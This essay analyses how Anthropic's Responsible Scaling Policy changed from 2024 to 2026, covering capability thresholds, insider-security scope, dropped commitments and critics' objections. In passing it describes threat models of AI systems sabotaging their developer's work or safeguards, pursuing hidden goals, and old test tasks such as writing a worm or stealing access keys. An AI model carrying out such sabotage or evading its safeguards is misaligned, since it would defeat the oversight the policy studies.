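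That reply is fairer than SaferAI's criticism, which compares a test for one danger with a definition of another. The closest successor to the old test is the checkpoint, which keeps the two-to-eight-hour level of difficulty but has no pass mark. SaferAI was right that ASL-3 would now apply later to models that act on their own. For weapons, however, the new threshold is arguably more exact. Anthropic had previously asked whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. In version 2.0, Anthropic specified an attacker with funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise, and compared what that person could do with the full model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023.

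The fixed date also helps with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS)'s earlier objection that a relative threshold loosens as the risk without AI grows. But Anthropic keeps its list of specific weapons capabilities secret, and planned to share it only with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Secrecy makes sense for such a list, but it leaves a watchdog like SaferAI with only the general definition.

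One reader criticized the policy more sharply in a comment on Anthropic's LessWrong announcement. Decisions to apply stricter safeguards had once depended on predefined tests, the reader wrote, but now depended on the personal judgement of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who had just become RSO. In the reader's account, employees would design and run tests as they went along, then send the results to a chief executive with a huge incentive to release the model. The old policy had already let Anthropic declare a test too conservative after a model failed it, and the reader considered the new one almost as flexible as a policy could be.

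Another reader pointed out two mistakes. First, version 1.0 had not specified any test in full detail either, or required Anthropic to design its tests before training. Second, the chief executive and the RSO would rule only on reports arguing that a model was below the threshold. On this view, they had gained the power to reject such a report, but not to overrule a finding that a model had reached the threshold.

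The critic withdrew both points and apologised, but still thought that Anthropic had weakened the policy by replacing a trigger that was at least meant to be objective with one produced by an internal process that the document barely described. The critic suspected that in practice Anthropic had always judged the risk by rough estimate, and was disappointed that it had now written this into the policy.

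The point about the veto is formally correct, but it probably understates the two executives' power. Version 2.0 gives them the "ultimate determination", and the people who write the reports work for them. If staff couldn't make the case and never sent the executives a report, stricter safeguards would follow, but this protection depends on staff being willing to hold the report back.

The same critic said the autonomy checkpoint committed Anthropic to no particular action, which was too harsh. Anthropic had promised to test for the full research threshold when it reached the checkpoint and to specify the safeguards for that threshold in more detail. Its security promise was weaker, because it only aimed to have met the ASL-3 standard by then or be close to meeting it.

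The reader who defended the veto also worried that, under the rewrite, if Anthropic discovered that a model it was selling needed ASL-3 safeguards, it could keep selling the model with interim measures in place, apparently indefinitely. Version 1.0 would have required Anthropic to stop supplying new customers and carry out a detailed post-mortem. Anthropic did not list this among the notable changes.

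Anthropic staff have not, as far as is known, replied to the objections about executive judgement and conflicts of interest. An employee did answer the accusation about yellow lines in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The employee said that Anthropic sometimes used "yellow line" as a name for the ASL-3 threshold once it had been turned into test scores, so the May report had changed only the terminology. On the separate question of how version 1.0 defined ASL-3 autonomy, the employee quoted Anthropic's disclosure about the changed tasks. This reply answers the suspicion that Anthropic had quietly lowered the status of the test, but it doesn't explain why the company changed the tasks before acknowledging the ambiguity.

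### A fixed score against an argued case

The old autonomy test had five tasks. One was to build a copy of Anthropic's service at a misspelled web address and use it to steal customers' access keys. Another was to write a simple worm, a program that spreads by itself, and infect undefended machines with it. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, which meant three of the five.

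Anthropic deliberately set the threshold low, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. The result still depends partly on luck. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ chance, or about 65%, of passing a given task in ten tries. If the five tasks are independent, it will pass at least three about 77% of the time. A model half as reliable on each try would still do so about 32% of the time. The score is therefore a rough warning rather than a measurement of danger, but outsiders can understand and check it.

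Suppose a model passes three tasks and Anthropic has no ASL-3 safeguards ready. Under version 1.0, Anthropic must pause training and investigate. If it decides the test was too cautious, it can write new tests and resume training, but only after the board has approved an amendment and the company has published it. Under version 2.0, the same result is one piece of evidence in a Capability Report. Staff may argue that a model able to write a simple worm is still far from able to replace a junior researcher, and they may be right. If the chief executive and the RSO agree, Anthropic need not pause training or hold a board vote. It would publish a summary of the report once it deployed the model.

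If a model passed only two tasks but showed an unexpected talent for AI research, nothing in the old autonomy test would stop Anthropic from proceeding. Under version 2.0, staff must explain the talent, and if they cannot show that the model is far from the threshold, the company must treat the threshold as crossed. In this case, requiring staff to make an argument is clearly safer than relying on the fixed test. A published test also becomes less reliable over time, because its tasks may end up in later models' training data. Version 1.0 allowed for this by letting Anthropic replace tasks that a model had memorised.

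SaferAI was therefore right that the public lost a way to catch Anthropic changing its mind, though the fixed score was a poor measure of danger. Anthropic could have kept a published score that forces a pause and used an argued case to decide what happens next. Version 2.0 includes a small part of this idea in a footnote, where Anthropic promised that its public updates would describe, "where possible", the test results that would indicate a model was no longer safe under ASL-2, but did not promise to pause when a model produced them.

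### The critics' later assessments

SaferAI remained critical of Anthropic's policy in July 2025, when it rated companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A score of 0% meant that a framework did not mention the principle, and 100% meant exemplary practice. SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, the highest mark of any company, but still classed it as weak. Anthropic's mark was also lower than in SaferAI's first round of ratings. The drop can't be attributed to version 2.0 alone, because Anthropic had amended the policy twice more by then.

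On LessWrong, a commenter who believed that Anthropic's employees took the policy seriously still expected its subjective criteria to mean whatever Kaplan and Amodei thought reasonable. Another critic, writing after Claude Opus 4's release in 2025, wished that Anthropic had set the research threshold at the old checkpoint, which the critic thought its models had roughly reached. To this critic, ASL-3 seemed a sensible precaution at that stage but too weak for a model that could really replace Anthropic's researchers.

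Anthropic later acknowledged part of the problem. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage work or safeguards. It had promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

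## The 2025 changes to security rules and the dropped duty to define the next safety level

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first time it had deployed a model under the stricter standard. It had amended the policy twice in the previous eight weeks. Version 2.1 dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance, and version 2.2 required ASL-3 security to stop fewer kinds of insiders.

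| Rule | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for the next level (changed 31 March 2025) | "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" | "reconsidering the whole list of Capability Thresholds whenever we upgrade our safeguards" |
| Insiders outside the scope of ASL-3 security (changed 14 May 2025) | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |

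Anthropic described the protections as a precaution. It had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold for helping novices with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, and that was enough under the policy to activate the protections. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing before it had a model that needed them, because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold.

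### The promise about the next level

Anthropic originally promised not to continue training a model past the ASL-3 warning tests until it had defined the tests for ASL-4, and to follow the same rule at each later level. When it found one danger, it would then already know which signs of the next to look for. In 2024, Nick Joseph used this promise to explain why Anthropic could leave ASL-4 vague for a while.

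In the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic argued that keeping the promise would make the policy needlessly complicated, since its thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The thresholds in the same version bear this out to some extent. Anthropic added one for weapons and split its threshold for AI research in two:

- **CBRN-4** (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons): a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the standard of a world-class one. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards against both misuse and theft.
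- **AI R&D-4:** the first half of the old threshold, automating an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic would need only ASL-3 security, plus a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.
- **AI R&D-5:** the second half, a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic would need at least ASL-4 security.

A model could therefore need stricter security without needing stricter protection against misuse, and two thresholds numbered 4 led to different safeguards. A single scale of safety levels doesn't fit this well. But Anthropic numbered the thresholds for each danger in order, so it could have kept the promise separately for each one, for example by defining the tests for CBRN-4 before it trained a model that might reach the weapons threshold below it. The reason Anthropic gave supports rewriting the promise more than dropping it.

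Under the new rule, Anthropic would reconsider its thresholds while upgrading its safeguards, and would also check that the model was well short of the next thresholds. The check is useful, and it requires some tests for the next level. But Anthropic could now design those tests while upgrading its safeguards, when it may already have a finished model to sell and know how that model performs.

### What Anthropic told its critics

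On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company was treating the model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the article was published, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

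When a forum writer repeated the accusation, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called it false. He wrote that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both before releasing it. The forum writer apologised and withdrew the claim. Lovely did not withdraw it, and replied that the 2023 promise had covered "warning sign evaluations" as well as thresholds. Lovely also pointed out that AI R&D-4 led to ASL-3 safeguards, so Hubinger should have named AI R&D-5. Outsiders will probably find the numbering even harder to follow than Hubinger did.

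Lovely was right about the tests, and Anthropic was right about the thresholds, which it had published seven weeks before the release. The original promise covered both the thresholds, which describe a danger, and the tests, which detect it. Anthropic described its tests for the next level in the report it published with Opus 4, but by then it had already run them on the model. The old rule required the tests to exist before Anthropic trained the model past the ASL-3 warning signs, and outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

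Anthropic never set out the ASL-4 safeguards in the policy either. In both 2025 versions, it planned to describe them "in a future update". In the next update, version 3.0, it stopped prescribing safeguards by level for future models.

Lovely also complained about how Anthropic had announced the change. Anthropic had disclosed it, but in a way that was easy to miss. The decision is plain in the changelog at the end of the policy. On its web page of updates, though, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the promise it replaced. Lovely later updated the article to note that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, did discuss the change.

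When Lovely asked what a commitment was worth if the company could walk it back, the spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time" and cited the roles of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that anyone at Anthropic could change the rules on a whim, but a weaker one to the worry that the company polices itself. Lovely suspected that the trust was behind schedule in appointing directors, because *TIME* had reported that it would appoint three of the five by November 2024, and Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in all. Anthropic had not answered a question about this when the article appeared.

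### Which insiders ASL-3 security must stop

For version 2.2 Anthropic rewrote one footnote, and it called the change a "minor revision". Before 14 May, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" and had exempted itself only from stopping highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Afterwards it promised controls against "basic insider risk". It defined the new terms by a person's access:

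- A basic insider has no access, lasting or temporary, to systems that process model weights.
- A sophisticated insider has lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access.

An employee with no skill at stealing therefore counts as sophisticated if their job gives them access to the relevant machines. The standard no longer required Anthropic to stop these employees, who are the people best placed to steal a model.

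The day after the release, a critic on LessWrong accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security standard at the last minute. Anthropic had not said how many employees had such access. The critic thought it could be a large share of the technical staff, if it included everyone who could work on the weights without going through a tightly restricted interface. The critic also pointed out that employees can easily judge security by asking themselves how they would steal the weights. Once the standard no longer covers theft by those employees, their answer doesn't show whether the company is meeting it.

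The security needed to stop such people can slow down research. Asked how, the critic gave the examples of having a second, randomly chosen person inspect every command that touches the weights, and cutting the office and data centre off from the internet. Anthropic may well have had good practical reasons for wanting a lower standard, but in the changelog it argued only that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not warrant that protection.

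### Testing the changelog's argument

For weapons, Anthropic argued in three steps:

1. The danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without its guards.
2. A universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the guards in general, is more likely to cause this than theft.
3. Relatively few employees could steal a model, so they do not significantly affect the risk.

The claim about large numbers fits the threshold, which is about novices, and the danger grows with the number of people able to attempt an attack. The claim about jailbreaks is also plausible, since anyone can copy a jailbreak from a web page, while running a stolen model takes expensive hardware. But Anthropic cannot recall stolen weights, whereas it can patch a jailbreak, and the ASL-3 deployment standard required it to do so promptly. Even if jailbreaks are the more likely route, theft might still be likely enough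 to matter.

The claim about the number of employees is the weakest. Even if few people could steal the weights, one thief who published or sold them could supply any number of users. The critic warned that as models become more valuable, people will have reasons to steal them that have nothing to do with weapons, and the copies may then spread. A smaller group of insiders does make theft less likely, but Anthropic did not say how small the group was.

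If theft mattered so little to the weapons threat, it would also be hard to see why Anthropic still required ASL-3 security against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. Anthropic could reasonably reply that outsiders outnumber its vetted staff and are more likely to be hostile, but outsiders often get in through an insider. In 2024 Anthropic itself thought a compromised employee device was the most likely way to lose a model's weights. Version 2.2 still covers hackers who hijack an honest employee's account, and the defences against them overlap with those against a dishonest employee. The critic doubted that Anthropic could stop defending against dishonest employees and remain "highly protected" against organised cybercrime.

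The critic had some sympathy for the view that theft matters little at the weapons threshold but objected much more strongly to the argument about AI research. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at AI R&D-4 is an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which generally requires no theft. Sabotage is a serious concern at that level, and Anthropic had to address it in its written case about misaligned goals. But a model that can replace junior researchers is also worth stealing. The critic guessed that it might speed up AI research by about half for a hostile or less careful developer.

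ASL-3 security also has to be good enough for every model between AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. The critic thought AI might be speeding up research fivefold by the top of that range. Anthropic's argument is most convincing for a model that has just reached AI R&D-4, and becomes less convincing as models improve. The critic wanted AI R&D-4 to trigger ASL-4 security, but thought even this would not stop a determined state.

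Anthropic's later recommendations partly support the critic. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research on a large scale, developers should show that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would get little help in causing a catastrophe. It counts a company's chief executive among these insiders. The recommendation applies to a higher threshold than AI R&D-4, and Anthropic does not commit to following it unilaterally. But Anthropic now treats human insiders as a danger in automated research, one it had largely set aside in its 2025 argument.

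### Suspicions about the timing

Most seriously, the critic suspected that Anthropic had briefly broken its own policy. Once the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, it had to have ASL-3 security or equally strong interim measures in place. If its measures met the new standard but not the old one, it might have been in breach until 14 May.

The critic also offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have used stopgaps that were too burdensome to keep, or a late security assessment might have exposed a weakness that Anthropic then covered temporarily. Anthropic might also have reached its finding about Opus 4 after the amendment, though that would have left only eight days before the release. The timing makes it reasonable to ask what prompted the amendment but doesn't establish the answer, and as far as is known, Anthropic has not given one publicly.

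The critic wrote that a temporary lapse in security for Opus 4 would not be a big deal and that other companies' commitments were worse. The larger complaint was that outsiders had to trust that Anthropic was complying. Lovely later called the security change a more significant retreat than the dropped promise about ASL-4.

In July 2025 an article by The Midas Project criticised the policy for high thresholds, last-minute changes and unclear language. The dates support the complaint about last-minute changes, at least for version 2.2. The thresholds are high, because Anthropic did not have to protect a model's weights against a state that specifically targeted the company until the model reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5. Whether they are too high depends on how much harm a stolen model below those thresholds could do, and Anthropic and its critics disagree about that. The best evidence of unclear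 language came four months later, when a security executive and a policy adviser at Anthropic tried to explain the new footnote.

### The argument over the word "insider"

In November 2025 the LessWrong writer Oliver Habryka (2025) made an accusation that did not depend on the timing. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, he argued that Anthropic was probably in breach of its promise to protect against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres, so a team at one of them, with an executive's backing, could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Protecting a model's weights from someone with that access is extremely hard.

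He thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He was concerned about whether the policy's words meant anything, but he did not call the arrangement especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments. When Habryka asked whether this covered a theft backed by a cloud company's executives, Clinton said the May update had dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy at Anthropic, also said the threat was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners.

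That defence works only if a cloud company's staff can be "insiders". Habryka and the people he had consulted took the word to mean Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. He estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers had expected. Karnofsky cited an American government definition to support the broader reading, but doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights.

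The footnote, however, refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which many more people may have than are authorised to handle the weights. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access and was "not sure (even after asking around)" why the text said something else. This weakened the defence, because if only people with authorised access are sophisticated insiders, a cloud executive without it is still in scope and Anthropic has to be able to stop them. Karnofsky guessed that such a theft would be difficult but was not confident, and he and Habryka did not agree on whether Anthropic was complying.

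Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the rule. In the current version, Anthropic promises "a number of noteworthy security controls" at the threshold for novices and recommends that the industry take precautions against "opportunistic theft". This wording is closer to Karnofsky's view of the threat, because a plot by a cloud executive is unlikely to count as opportunistic. However, it is harder for outsiders to check than the old list of attackers.

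### Two readings of ASL-3 security

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026, Karnofsky said there had been confusion about what Anthropic was trying to achieve with ASL-3 security. Some people believed it should prevent even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky called unrealistic in the time the company had. Others believed the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thought Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without some of the measures it had worked on hardest.

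The main measures were egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the company's systems. A model's weights are a very large file, so under these limits a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and staff would have more chance to notice. Karnofsky considered the controls "a pretty good bet" and credited the policy with helping Anthropic build up its security work more quickly. But he worried that the focus on weights had led the company to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect it against a wider range of attacks.

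Karnofsky's account strongly supports the complaint about unclear language, because people cannot work reliably towards a standard if they disagree about whom it is supposed to stop. It also undermines Anthropic's description of the May amendment as minor. The two readings of the standard differ over the same people whom version 2.2 excluded, and Karnofsky judged that Anthropic could not meet one reading but had probably already met the other.

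The suspected breach remains unproven. The old footnote was closer to the ambitious reading, because it exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, though the promise to deal with "most" insider risk left some room for a less ambitious one. If the ambitious reading was correct, Anthropic would probably have needed stopgaps before 14 May. Karnofsky did not say which reading had applied or whether Anthropic had used stopgaps. He was also giving his own views, so they are not a concession by Anthropic.

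His remarks do little to settle the complaint about high thresholds. He thought Anthropic had no plausible way to reach ASL-4 security in time without something like a pause, and this view became part of his case for rewriting the policy. He did not argue that the company should have required ASL-4 security sooner.

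## February 2026: Anthropic's case for dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic replaced its whole policy on 24 February 2026. Version 2.2 had required it to hold back a model that reached a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 kept the existing safeguards but dropped the promise to wait for ones not yet built. The company gave its reasons in an announcement that day, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the new policy at much greater length on LessWrong in a personal capacity. Many critics cared most about whether Anthropic had broken a promise, but several also disputed the reasoning, and Karnofsky answered some of them.

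### What replaced the promise

Anthropic built version 3.0 around a table of four dangers. For each one, it separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon, made by people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams have not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
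| New types of weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that could resist state hackers |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
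| Automated research | Experimental security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests and externally reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument that covers top-tier states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations on known weapons and sabotage but doesn't guarantee it. It makes no such prediction about new weapons or automated research. A LessWrong reader who liked the overall approach asked whether people should expect damage far beyond COVID-19 if Anthropic carried out only its own plan for new weapons and other developers did no better. Nobody from Anthropic appears to have answered.

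Under the recommendations, developers would mostly have to present an argument and could choose the controls themselves. Karnofsky compared this to US drug approval, in which a company has to argue that its product is safe. He said he would offer the same text to a government that suddenly wanted to regulate AI strictly.

Version 3.0 also dropped some narrower rules. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis updated in March 2026, Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic no longer commits to writing the case about misaligned goals that the AI R&D-4 threshold used to require, though its Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground. They also noted that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks from the policy without saying why.

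The new Risk Reports have to state how much risk remains after safeguards, whether a model has crossed any threshold, and whether Anthropic is meeting its own recommendations for the industry. They must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because competitors pose the danger anyway, it has to describe what it knows about those competitors and what it has done to press for regulation.

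The reader who asked about new weapons also found a gap in this procedure. Anthropic has to publish its judgement of risks and benefits, but the policy doesn't require the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to act on it. The wording allows them to conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits and still release the model, although they would have to publish that conclusion.

Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which here means models past the automated-research threshold:

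- **A clear lead.** If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Careful competitors.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary.
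- **A better safeguard elsewhere.** If a competitor greatly reduces a risk with a measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic therefore still promises to delay in two situations, but it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. The promise about careful competitors is particularly easy to escape, because a single careless developer cancels it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic was "committed to doing as well or better" if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026) that this meant being as responsible as the least responsible major rival. Karnofsky said the commitments were meant to signal intentions,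 and that both their benefits and their drawbacks were "pretty low".

### How the company and its staff explained the change

In its announcement, Anthropic compared the policy's results with what it had hoped for in 2023. It counted the ASL-3 safeguards as a success because it had built them alone and at reasonable cost. It was also pleased that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such documents. But it said the thresholds had not produced agreement about the risks and governments had moved slowly.

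Anthropic blamed a combination of ambiguous evidence of danger, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher safety levels that a single company would find very hard to meet. It had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for rejecting that option, since a quiet redefinition would have attracted less criticism and left the public worse informed.

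The announcement does not mention pausing. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky called the move away from an implied promise to pause the biggest change in the new version. He also explained the change differently than the announcement did. He said that the weak prospects for regulation were not new and that he didn't think the catastrophic risk from current models was high. The main reason, in his view, was that the old policy had design flaws. One flaw, which the announcement left out, was that the threat of a pause was putting pressure on the company's risk assessments. He acknowledged that people at Anthropic gave different accounts of what had changed, and said this was because they had understood the original goals differently.

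Kaplan told *TIME* that it made no sense for Anthropic to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that stopping its training would not help anyone. He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

If Anthropic dropped the promise because of politics and competition, it should be willing to restore it when those conditions improve. But Karnofsky wrote that he did not think such unilateral commitments had ever been a good idea. On his account, a better political climate might lead to a law requiring a pause, but not to a return to the old policy.

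### Risk that depends on every developer

Anthropic's central claim in version 3.0 is that society should care about the total risk from AI, whichever company it comes from. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advanced. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

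A pause by Anthropic would make the world less safe only if it made other developers more dangerous, and the existence of several developers doesn't show that it would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two competitors each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, that Anthropic has a 2% chance, and that these risks are independent. The total risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98), or about 11.6%. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 9.8%. Just to cancel that benefit, the pause would have to raise each competitor's risk from 5% to about 6%.

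A pause by Anthropic could make the world less safe, because competitors might race harder to win its customers or lose the benefit of its research. But Anthropic gave no estimate of either effect, and it has an obvious interest in believing that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier.

Earlier versions had allowed for reckless competitors too, but in narrower terms. Williams and Freund traced how the old escape clause widened between the first two versions, and version 3.0 went further:

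| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the safeguards it thought necessary |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | In an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 | If another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 | For the more advanced dangers, at its own discretion, except in the two situations where it promises to delay |

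Under version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards on the grounds that a competitor had already created most of the risk, but it also had to admit how high the overall risk was and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was now willing to cross a threshold before anyone else, even if that added a good deal of risk. This is a fair description of a close race, because the promise to delay applies when Anthropic has a clear lead, not when it is only slightly ahead. Williams and Freund described the same shift as a change of baseline, from strong safeguards that Anthropic reserved the right to weaken to weaker ones that it strengthens if others do or if it has a clear lead.

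In a LessWrong discussion, a defender of Anthropic said that the company would probably pause only where it would have wanted to anyway. A commenter replied that everyone had always known a pause would look unattractive in the middle of a race, and that the commitment existed for exactly that reason. The commenter compared it to nuclear deterrence. Retaliation does no good once the other side has launched its missiles, but the threat of retaliation can prevent the launch if the other side believes it. By the same logic, a promise to pause can discourage a race only if the company will keep it even when that puts it at a disadvantage. The commenter wasn't sure that a credible promise would have prevented the race, but pointed out that the failure of a promise nobody could rely on doesn't show that a credible one would have failed too.

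Karnofsky does not appear to have replied to this objection, which is one of the better ones. The nuclear comparison is imperfect because retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a pause mostly hurts the company that pauses and may well help its competitors. Anthropic's promise could not have deterred a reckless developer, but it might have reassured a careful one that Anthropic would not overtake it if it slowed down. That reassurance is lost if everyone knows that Anthropic will decide whether to pause only when the time comes.

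Karnofsky's answer to a related question suggests why he would not have been persuaded. Asked whether Anthropic was announcing that it would be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, he said the race did not fit that model. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players would all be better off if they all held back, but each one gains by defecting. He believed that some companies, which he did not name, were close behind the leaders and would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Any player in a prisoner's dilemma would take advantage of others holding back, so he presumably meant that these companies don't want a mutual pause either. If he is right, only a law will move them, which fits poorly with Anthropic's plan to promote its recommendations partly through "example-setting".

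### Safeguards that might take years

Karnofsky said people had generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model reached CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, the thresholds for helping state weapons programmes and for dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then unless the company paused, "potentially for years", or restricted its models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

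Karnofsky and Anthropic both cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, concludes that the security level it calls SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. But SL5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable attackers. For new weapons and automated research, Anthropic itself recommends something closer to SL4, the level below. The RAND quotation is good evidence that a company cannot secure arbitrarily powerful AI by itself, which is the question Karnofsky was answering when he used it. It is weaker evidence about the next level, where readers must rely mostly on his judgement and the company's.

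Few critics disputed that judgement. Oliver Habryka, who had said in 2025 that Anthropic was probably missing its existing security commitments, said he had long told its employees that they could not keep out state hackers, and that most of them had dismissed him. He thought Anthropic was always going to either ruin itself or change the commitment. Unlike Karnofsky, he concluded that because the company had badly misjudged a problem in computer security, a mature field, people should doubt its confidence about whether its models have hidden dangerous goals, which is much harder to establish.

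Another commenter wondered why security was such an obstacle when the US government was already using Claude to process classified information. Others replied that a closed government network might be reasonably secure, but Anthropic also kept the same weights in data centres connected to the internet. One estimated that taking those offline would cost the company 99% of its income. The commenter then suggested doing only the most sensitive AI research on protected servers. The reply was that setting up the necessary infrastructure would halt frontier training for months, if not years. As far as is known, none of them had inside knowledge, but their estimates agree with Karnofsky's.

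Karnofsky also argued more broadly that nobody could confidently promise success against the dangers that come from the models themselves, and he said this was the only thing he was confident about. He reasoned that nobody knows how large the risk of a power-hungry AI system is, that some of the problems may not appear until systems are very advanced, and that much of the research is exploratory. AI might speed up that research enough to solve the problem, or developers might be left with an educated guess.

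For a critic who puts avoiding harm first, all of this is a reason not to build the models. Anthropic took roughly that position in its first policy, where it wrote that even if other companies' models pose a danger, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The LessWrong writer aysja quoted this line when criticizing the new version. Karnofsky's case for going ahead anyway depends on the claim about total risk, so anyone who rejects that claim has little reason to be persuaded by the difficulty of building the safeguards.

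### The grey zone

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm the world. The company would pause or add safeguards, publish its evidence and call on governments to act. Nick Joseph was still counting on this in 2024.

Karnofsky now thinks there is a long grey zone in which a company can no longer show that risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. He gave biological weapons as the example. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. The company gave the same account in its announcement and added a reason to expect the problem to continue: laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

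Karnofsky argued that a company that paused in the grey zone would look "deluded and over-alarmist". The pause would encourage its competitors, who would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also thought that the leader in a race could most credibly propose a draw, so a company that fell behind might have less influence over regulation.

The biological weapons example supports the claim about evidence well. The claim about how people would react is a forecast, and Williams and Freund partly disagreed with it. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have spurred others to act. They doubted that a Risk Report would have the same effect, even if it called the risk unacceptably high and the company went ahead anyway. They are very likely right about this comparison, because the company gives up a great deal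 by pausing and very little by publishing a report. But a pause could still fail to spur others to act if they thought Anthropic was mistaken about the risks.

I.M.J. McInnis, another LessWrong writer, objected that Karnofsky treated political will as something beyond anyone's influence. McInnis argued that Dario Amodei's earlier essays had helped make a pause seem absurd, and that Amodei could help build support for one by saying plainly that it was possible and desirable. Karnofsky does not appear to have answered this. Williams and Freund made a similar but milder argument that if only regulation can solve the problem, then by its own logic Anthropic must push harder for regulation than it had.

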